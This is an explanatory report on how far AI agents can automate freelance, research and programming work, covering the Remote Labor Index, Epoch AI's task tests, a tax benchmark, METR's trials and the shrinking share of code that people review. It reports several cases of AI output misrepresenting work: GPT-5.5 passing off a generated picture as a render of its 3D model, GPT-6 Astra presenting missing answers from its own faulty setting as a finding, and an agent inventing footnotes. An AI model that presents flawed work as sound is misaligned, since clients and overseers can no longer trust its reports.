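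*Remote Labor Index* makes ten of its projects public and keeps the other 230 private so that developers can't train models on them, which also makes the test hard for outsiders to check. In its catalogue of benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI rates the test "Not enough info".

An AI agent receives the brief and the files, works without human help and submits its deliverable. Trained evaluators then compare this with the freelancer's version and choose one of three ratings:

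1. The AI's work is worse than the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

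Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4 percent agreement, but evaluators who reject nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of deliverables would agree on 95 percent of them (0.975² + 0.025²). The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree about borderline work, and such agreement matters more as AI improves.

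The three ratings also leave out the common case where the AI's work is worse than the freelancer's but still good enough for the client. About half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval were of this kind. Freelancers presumably chose good examples of their work to sell, which further raises the standard the AI has to meet. The automation rate may therefore understate how much of the AI's work real clients would accept.

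### A floor plan and a fake bathroom

In one project, a client who wants to redesign a bathroom supplies 12 files, including a scanned floor plan from the land register, site photos and measurements. The freelancer has to produce a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom.

People usually make such pictures by building a 3D model of the room and rendering it, which means having software calculate how the room would look. The picture then shows the same walls and fittings as the model, so the client can see whether the bath fits before anyone orders one.

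GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was a malformed set of shapes with no surface materials, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The picture didn't show the room GPT-5.5 had modelled, so the client couldn't rely on it to plan the renovation.

Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three AI systems shown. It also did best at redesigning an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape, though on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The third project was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. Newer models produced smoother animation and matched the sound better. The centre nevertheless judged that a client would not accept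 Fable 5's work on any of the three projects.

Scale Labs had earlier sorted the failures of older agents by type, and a project could fail in more than one way. Of the failed projects, 45.6 percent were of poor quality and 35.7 percent were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too early. Another problem was technical faults such as corrupt files, which affected 17.6 percent. In 14.8 percent, the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape between two views.

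An agent can fix many missing or corrupt files if it opens its work before submitting it. Amateurish design is harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise it first. The early successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

### From 6 projects to 51

When the index came out, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5 percent of the projects. By late 2026 the best rate on Scale Labs' list was 21.25 percent. The published rates correspond to these numbers of projects:

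| AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's pass rate as 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That rate means Fable 5 had passed 35 of them. The later figure of 15.8 percent fits 38 passes out of 240, so the researchers apparently tested the other 22 projects afterwards and Fable 5 passed three.

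Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals, but one can estimate how much a rate depends on which projects happened to be in the test. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 95 percent margin of error would be roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With *p* = 0.2125 and *n* = 240, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The order of the top three models could easily change with a different set of projects, but the rise from 2.5 to 21 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

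### Better models or better conditions

The later models also worked under better conditions. In the original tests, each agent had a budget of $30 per project and used either typed commands or a screen, keyboard and mouse. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, which are Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents. It gave them a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

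The centre also added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists faults. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The centre found that this improved the results but did not publish by how much.

The budget rose to $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and to $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5 costs more per token, so it would have reached a $50 limit before finishing many projects.

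Scale Labs' ranking does not include an old model run under the new conditions, so the rise from Opus 4.6's 10 projects to Opus 4.8's 20 could come from the model, the scaffold or both. Fable 5 used the same scaffold as Opus 4.8 and passed 38 projects, 18 more than Opus 4.8. That is over half of the 32 projects gained between October 2025 and July 2026. Some of this increase may come from Fable 5's larger budget, but most of it probably reflects a better model, since the extra money was mainly meant to cover higher prices.

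The budget also affects whether using the AI saves money. Suppose a client gives 100 projects to Fable 5 and hires freelancers for the ones it fails. If every attempt used the full $150, the client would pay $15,000 for the AI and avoid about 16 freelance fees, worth roughly $10,000 at the average price. Actual spending must have been lower, because the centre set the limit so that most projects would finish below it, but the calculation also leaves out the cost of finding the 16 good deliverables.

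Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, "autoflation", which leaves out more. For each project, they take the cheapest option that succeeds, either AI or a freelancer:

autoflation = 1 − (total of the cheapest successful options / total of the freelancers' prices)

Suppose freelancers charge $200 for each of ten projects, and an AI costs $20 per attempt but completes only one. Using the cheapest successful option for each project would cost 9 × $200 + $20 = $1,820 instead of $2,000, so autoflation is 9 percent. But to save that much, the client would have to know in advance which project the AI could complete. A client who tried the AI on all ten would pay $200 for the attempts and $1,800 for freelancers to do the other nine, and so save nothing.

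### Why the AI judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. This was an agent that opened both deliverables in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four older systems, as the human evaluators had. Then they used it on two newer models:

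| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The centre explains that judging these projects requires the same skills as doing them. A judge has to open the 3D project and look at the shapes to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake. Current agents are weak at using such software, so an AI judge may look only at the picture and approve it.

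The way the researchers set the threshold probably contributed. It made the judge accept the right number of older deliverables, but the judge could still have accepted the wrong ones. Most of the older work had obvious faults, so a judge could reject it without looking closely. Newer models' work looks much better, so more of it passes a superficial check.

The judge was still useful for ranking models. Its ranking closely matched the human evaluators', with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). But a client couldn't use it to decide which deliverables to pay for. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 15, so the evaluators rejected at least 28 of the 43. The critic in the July scaffold probably has similar weaknesses, since it is also an AI agent that inspects files.

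### Long projects were no harder

Success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall for projects that had taken a professional longer. For the newest models in the July results, they stayed flat or rose slightly. The centre therefore decided not to calculate time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI.

The reason seems to be that the kind of work matters more than its length. A skilled musician can transcribe a short piece of music by ear fairly quickly, but current models can't do it reliably. They also can't play-test a real-time game. Yet in minutes, they can finish some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours. If a test's long projects include more illustration and its short ones more transcription, AI may do better on the long ones.

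Longer projects may still be harder within one kind of work, such as programming. The index can't show this well. GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 only 20, so dividing the projects by length and type leaves very few successes in each group.

### What the index covers

The projects include a lot of visual and multimedia work, such as 3D design, architecture, video and audio. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier tests focused on software, research and writing, while freelance work is much more varied, so they started with all 64 of Upwork's work categories.

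The index includes only 23 of these categories. It excludes physical work and anything that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as code that runs on a server.

The last exclusion skews the projects towards visual and audio work. An AI that fails to animate an advertisement may still write a good contract or reconcile a set of accounts, so the 21 percent rate is a poor estimate of how much legal or administrative work AI can do. It may well be too low for office work that consists mostly of text and numbers.

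In other respects the projects are easier than a job. The brief and files contain all the information the agent needs, so it doesn't have to ask what the client wants or respond when the client changes their mind. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but considered the tasks too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

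### Anson Ho's three tasks

Epoch AI instead tested AI on work its own staff do. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, began with three tasks in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers because developers want to run them quickly and automatically. He gave up some rigour and asked whether he would use the result. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and the AI failed all three.

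| Task | Result | Ho's date for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web page that runs an economic model | The page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | Ho would have preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Some of the text transferred, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

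For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in total. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but the revisions also contained new errors. By then Ho had spent time on instructions, checking and comments, and still had to write the article.

The publishing task was the least demanding for a person. Ho spends about two hours on it, copying text, attaching images and adding footnotes. Claude had trouble even copying the text out of Google Docs. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

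Ho gave each task a 5 or 10 percent chance of success by the end of 2026. He did not expect to lose his job when AI could do all three, because he would move on to other work. For example, if AI prepared better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to understand the guest's answers and think of good follow-ups during the conversation. He thinks people often overlook such tasks until AI has taken over the more obvious ones.

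### Epoch AI's 11 tasks

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had to find the relevant information there, as an agent does in APEX-Agents. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

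The researchers marked each result against a rubric of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

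The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart so crowded with information that it was hard to read. A staff designer made a simple chart from the same instructions.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget too low, so in 22 percent of runs those models ran out of tokens before they could answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

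Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. These included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

These tests are more realistic than most, but they cover only a few tasks at one research organisation with its own house style. Another employer might accept the crowded chart, but would be less likely to accept the experiment.

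### Why 65 percent of a rubric is not 65 percent automated

An employer can automate a task only if the whole result is good enough, and each requirement is another chance to fail, as with AutomationBench's checks. If a research report has 20 requirements and an AI has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each one, it would almost never meet them all. To meet them all half the time, it would need a 96.6 percent chance on each (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5).

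The score doesn't measure time saved either. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research questions but had more difficulty turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

Suppose the report takes an employee ten hours and the AI's version meets 13 of the 20 requirements. The employee doesn't know which 13, so she spends three hours checking everything. If the seven faults are in the hardest parts, fixing them might take another five hours, which would save her two of the ten. If one of the faults is a setting like Astra's token budget, she may have to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, and would then save no time.

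An AI that scores 65 percent could still be useful. If its faults are easy to see and quick to fix, the employee could save most of the ten hours. That would be augmentation, and the rubric score alone doesn't show how much of it to expect.

### The task that Epoch removed

Epoch's test originally included a simpler chart task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. The people at Epoch who used to do this task now let AI do much of it in their daily work. The task is small, but few benchmarks test whether AI's work is good enough to be used this way.

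Removing such tasks keeps a test useful for comparing new models, but it also lowers the scores. Suppose an AI meets all the requirements of the chart task and averages 65 percent on the other 11. Its average would be about 68 percent with the chart task included and 65 percent without it.

With one task the difference is small, but it grows if a test keeps replacing the tasks that AI can do. In this invented example, an AI improves by 20 points on every task in a year, up to the maximum of 100:

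| Task | First year | Second year, same tasks | Second year, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | Removed |
| B | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| D | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| E | Not in the test | Not in the test | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 77.5% | 60% |

On the original tasks, the AI's average rises from 60 to 77.5 percent, and it can now do one of the four without correction. On the revised test, its average hasn't changed and it still can't do any of the tasks, so someone who followed only the published average would conclude that the AI hadn't improved.

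The same effect makes Epoch's headline result look slightly worse than it is. No model met the standard on the 11 tasks, but the researchers had already removed one that a model could usually do. If researchers remove every task AI has mastered, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. Listing the removed tasks alongside the current score would show how much work AI had taken over.

### What the client did not ask

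Even realistic tasks usually specify what the AI should produce, but in some professions, part of the work is noticing a problem the client hasn't mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this with 50 tax assignments based on real professional practice. Each comes with documents, typically about 30, that may be incomplete or contradict one another. In one assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews in five states, where it may also owe tax.

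In another assignment, a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, wants to know whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

If Anna sells in October 2026, the five years begin in October 2021, and she lived in the flat for two years and ten months of them. If she sells in January 2027, the total is two years and seven months. Either date qualifies, but the total shrinks with every month she waits. After August 2027 it falls below two years, and she could lose the exclusion.

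GPT-6 Astra correctly told Anna that both dates would work, but it never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, so asking it again would probably not have helped. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the deadline all five times.

Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass if it meets at least 95 percent of the criteria for the assignment. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent of the time, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6 percent and Opus 5.5 with 9.2 percent. Surge AI published no score for human tax advisers. It sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models still have much to learn. These pass rates can't be compared with Epoch's 65 percent, which is the average share of requirements met, because a model that met 90 percent of the criteria on every tax assignment would have a pass rate of zero.

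Anna would find it hard to check Astra's advice, because everything in it about her two dates is correct. To notice the missing deadline, she would need to know the rule well enough to apply it to a date she hadn't asked about.

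## Programming: how much supervision AI work needs

AI does a larger share of the work in programming than in any other kind of knowledge work, partly because a programmer who gets code from AI can at least run it, whereas Anna could not easily check the tax advice about her flat. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's interface for developers, and no other field for more than a few percent. Programming is therefore the best place to see what people still do once AI produces most of the output.

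### What "written by AI" counts

Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Across the company, Claude writes about 80 percent of the code that gets merged, meaning added to the official version of a program, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy head of security. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

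The share seems to be lower elsewhere. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of their code in 2025. This figure is smaller than Google's despite the looser definition, though the survey covers an earlier period.

All these figures describe who wrote the code, but writing code is only part of a programmer's work. Suppose the pump firm asks a programmer for a tool that fills in customers' discounts. She spends three hours finding out from the account managers which discounts can be combined, and half an hour writing instructions. Claude writes 400 lines in ten minutes. She then spends two hours testing the tool and rewriting 20 lines. The tool has taken her five and a half hours of work, even though AI wrote 95 percent of the code.

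AI's share of code can also be high because it writes extra code. Clinton writes that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If people write 20 percent of that, they write 1.6 times their whole earlier output (0.2 × 8). This seems unlikely, so the two figures probably measure code differently. Even so, most of what AI writes at Anthropic must be code that nobody would have written before.

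Engineers approve the AI work counted in Google's 75 percent, and Clinton describes Anthropic's engineers as directing the work, setting its intent and "owning final approval". Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

### METR's trials with programmers

In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, according to an update by METR (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, according to a blog post by Dubach.

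The trial is now a historical result, because it mostly predates the agents programmers use today. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that newer models did, since they needed far less guidance. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is still a good reason to distrust programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them.

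METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were citing the 18 percent as an established gain, although METR considered the data unreliable.

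The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

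An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 10 percent of the time on the shorter tasks and cuts the longer ones to 2 hours each, which halves her total time from 80 hours to 40. If she submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial will find a saving of 10 percent.

METR therefore believes the true saving was probably larger than it estimated. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data, in which the overall speed-up was 6 percent, and found effects of 5 to 25 percent depending on the developer and the task. The higher estimates come from assumptions the analyst chose to test how much selection could matter.

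Timing tasks has also become difficult. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs can't easily tell how long the first task took. She may also take on jobs she would never have done by hand, so counting the hours saved on them would overstate what she gained. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced. It warned that respondents have trouble answering such questions accurately.

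### Twice as many changes at one company

Other researchers have avoided the recruitment problem by counting what programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. His measure was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it.

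The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the old level with heavier use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so the comparison can't separate AI's effect from other causes. AI's total effect therefore lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

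A target like this gives developers a reason to cheat, for example by splitting one change into three, but he and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 percent in code collections started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's 2025 result, which came from developers working on mature projects.

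The number of reverts (changes that someone later undid) per developer rose to about 1.4 times the old level, but the number of changes grew faster, so the share of changes reverted did not rise. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it held up, because a revert requires somebody to notice a fault soon after the merge, and developers rarely revert code that is merely hard to maintain.

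Meanwhile, people reviewed a smaller share of the code. Between early 2025 and the end of the study, the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By the end, about nine times as many pull requests got no human review.

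Many of the remaining reviews were brief. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half were approved without comment throughout. People still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, because there were so many more of them. Reviewers were doing more work, but not enough to keep up with the increase in pull requests.

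### From code to release

After a change is merged, more steps remain before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these steps on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

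They distinguished three generations of tools. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. The second is agents that edit files while the developer watches, and the third is agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. The table adds up the effects of all three.

| Stage | What it involves | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Writing or changing the text | 17.3 times |
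| Files | Fitting the lines into parts of a program | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saving a set of related changes with a description | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Proposing the changes for merging | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Contributing to separate programs | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Packaging a numbered version for users | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. However much code is written, someone still has to check that each change works as described, ask for corrections, reconcile it with changes colleagues made at the same time, and decide when the whole program is ready for users.

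Part of the drop comes from how the stages are counted. AI tends to write longer code than people do, which inflates the first row. A release with ten new features counts the same as one with five, so output could rise without more releases. The last row also includes nothing for the third generation of tools, because those agents could not publish releases themselves. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use. Still, the 2.5-times increase in pull requests is close to what He and colleagues found inside a company.

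Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not grown. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not found them yet.

The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues found that output among early users of Claude Code jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that better models were the main cause. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull ahead of non-users after new models came out. The second finding is imprecise because few developers at the company still worked without AI by then. If better models are the cause, other companies can expect similar gains as soon as they buy them, but the gains will take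 longer if practice matters more.

### How programmers supervise an agent

Supervision starts with instructions, some of which engineers need to write only once. Anthropic's engineers keep files of standing rules that Claude reads before it writes code. Clinton says that when an agent finds a new type of security fault, the engineers update the relevant file so that Claude avoids it in future.

Instructions are rarely complete, so questions come up during the work. Anthropic examined 500,000 cases where Claude Code stopped by itself. In 35 percent of them, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

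By default, Claude Code also asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can switch this off. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

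Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when needed, instead of approving every step. These users may also give Claude harder tasks, on which people interrupt more anyway. In either case, they saved less supervision than the drop in approvals suggests.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. These figures predate today's leading models, which probably run for longer.

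People supervised AI agents less on complex work. They were involved in some way in 87 percent of the simplest actions that agents took through Anthropic's developer interface, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent of the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. In Latent Space's tests of GPT-6 Astra, one main agent started, monitored and stopped the others, so the tester did not have to instruct each one.

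*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes how the Claude Code team tests and reviews code once it is written. Claude first runs the program's tests, and a second copy of Claude that has not seen the earlier work reads the changes. More agents then look for faults and vote on which findings are real. Finally, software sorts each change by risk to decide how many people, if any, must review it. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents.

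Under the team's rule, "You land it, you own it", the person who merges a change is still responsible for any faults in it. InfoQ reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the program in mind, so that responsibility is harder to exercise than it used to be. A company can also accidentally allow changes through without human approval. Anthropic warns in a course for developers that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so companies should require approval from named people.

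### How much review limits the total gain

If AI speeds up only the writing, the time for everything else sets a limit on the total gain. Programmers know this rule as Amdahl's law. If *s* is the share of time that goes on writing code, and AI makes the writing *k* times as fast, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If writing takes no time, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − *s*). The consultancy Bain estimated that writing and testing code make up 25 to 35 percent of software work, according to Dubach. Even if AI did all of that instantly, output would rise to between 1.33 and 1.54 times its old level. Review time limited the gain on GDPval in the same way, since experts needed 109 minutes to review a task.

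The limit can tighten when there is more to review. In the next table, a hypothetical team working by hand spends four hours on each change, two of them writing code. AI then reduces the writing time to zero.

| Who does what | Specify | Write | Review | Test and release | Total per change | Changes in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 60 min | 120 min | 30 min | 30 min | 240 min | 10 |
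| AI writes | 60 min | 0 | 30 min | 30 min | 120 min | 20 |
| AI writes, review takes twice as long | 60 min | 0 | 60 min | 30 min | 150 min | 16 |
| The same, but people review one change in four | 60 min | 0 | 15 min | 30 min | 105 min | 23 |
| AI writes and reviews | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 30 min | 90 min | 27 |

If writing code took no time, the team's output would double. If reviewers then needed an hour per change instead of half an hour, output would rise by only 60 percent. Slower review is realistic, because the median change at the company that He and colleagues studied became almost twice as long, and changes written by AI spent about 20 percent longer in review than comparable ones written by people.

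In the last row, nobody reviews the AI's work, yet output is only 2.7 times that of programming by hand. People spend two thirds of the remaining time deciding what to build, so that becomes the main limit on output once review is removed.

The team in the table can use the hours saved on writing for its other work. Demirer and colleagues worked out a stricter case, in which people put no more effort into the later stages than before. The largest possible gain when code becomes unlimited is then:

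largest gain = (1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

Here *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of code rises by 1 percent from its level without AI, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace human effort in the later stages. The formula applies when *σ* is below 1, meaning code is a poor replacement. The researchers estimated *σ* at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If *θ* is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26 percent. If *θ* is 0.9, meaning output depends almost entirely on code, output slightly more than doubles.

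Dubach cites a similar review backlog in data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91 percent, and standard measures of how fast and reliably they delivered software did not change. Demirer, quoted by MIT Sloan, advises managers to look at where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

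### When AI checks AI

Software companies have concluded that AI should review code too. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, called the queue of unreviewed changes "the new constraint". Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, writes that on his team an agent also commonly fixes failed tests, answers reviewers' comments and resolves conflicts with other people's changes, often before the author of the change is back at the desk.

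Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of an AI code review at $15 to $25. At the company in He and colleagues' study, Claude Code cost about $19 per pull request in April 2026 ($856 / 44.3), so checking a change with AI can cost about as much as writing it with AI. An AI review is still cheap compared with one by an engineer at $100 an hour, who would have to finish in 9 to 15 minutes to cost the same.

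The argument for AI review is strongest where software can determine whether the code is right. An agent can run a thousand tests, read the error messages and try again until every test passes, without anyone watching. Some security rules can also be tested, such as Clinton's example that one user must never be able to read another's data. Clinton also points out that human reviewers regularly miss security faults, and Willison quotes the Claude Code team's view that whether a person has read a change is only "an imprecise proxy" for its risks and the kind of check it needs.

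Results in practice support this up to a point. On the Claude Code team, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, and the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40 percent. With exactly twice as many changes and a 40 percent lower share, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Clinton reports that the software company Intercom approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically, and that it doubled the number of updates it deployed while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. Anthropic sells the tools involved, and neither result comes from a controlled comparison.

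Clinton also estimates that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement, but about two thirds would still have got through.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. One agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The average score did not change significantly. The reviewer raised legitimate points, but a weaker agent making the fixes could damage correct code. More rounds of review do not guarantee better code either. One change on the Claude Code team went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and InfoQ reports that the AI reviewer focused mostly on code that predated the change.

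A reviewer also adds little if it misses the same faults as the writer or an earlier reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 80 of 100 faults. About four faults get past both if the reviewers miss them independently (100 × 0.2²), but 20 do if both miss the same ones, and the second review then finds nothing new. Clinton argues that Anthropic avoids this by giving each review agent a narrow job and separate information, so that the agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but paddo objects that all the agents are still Claude.

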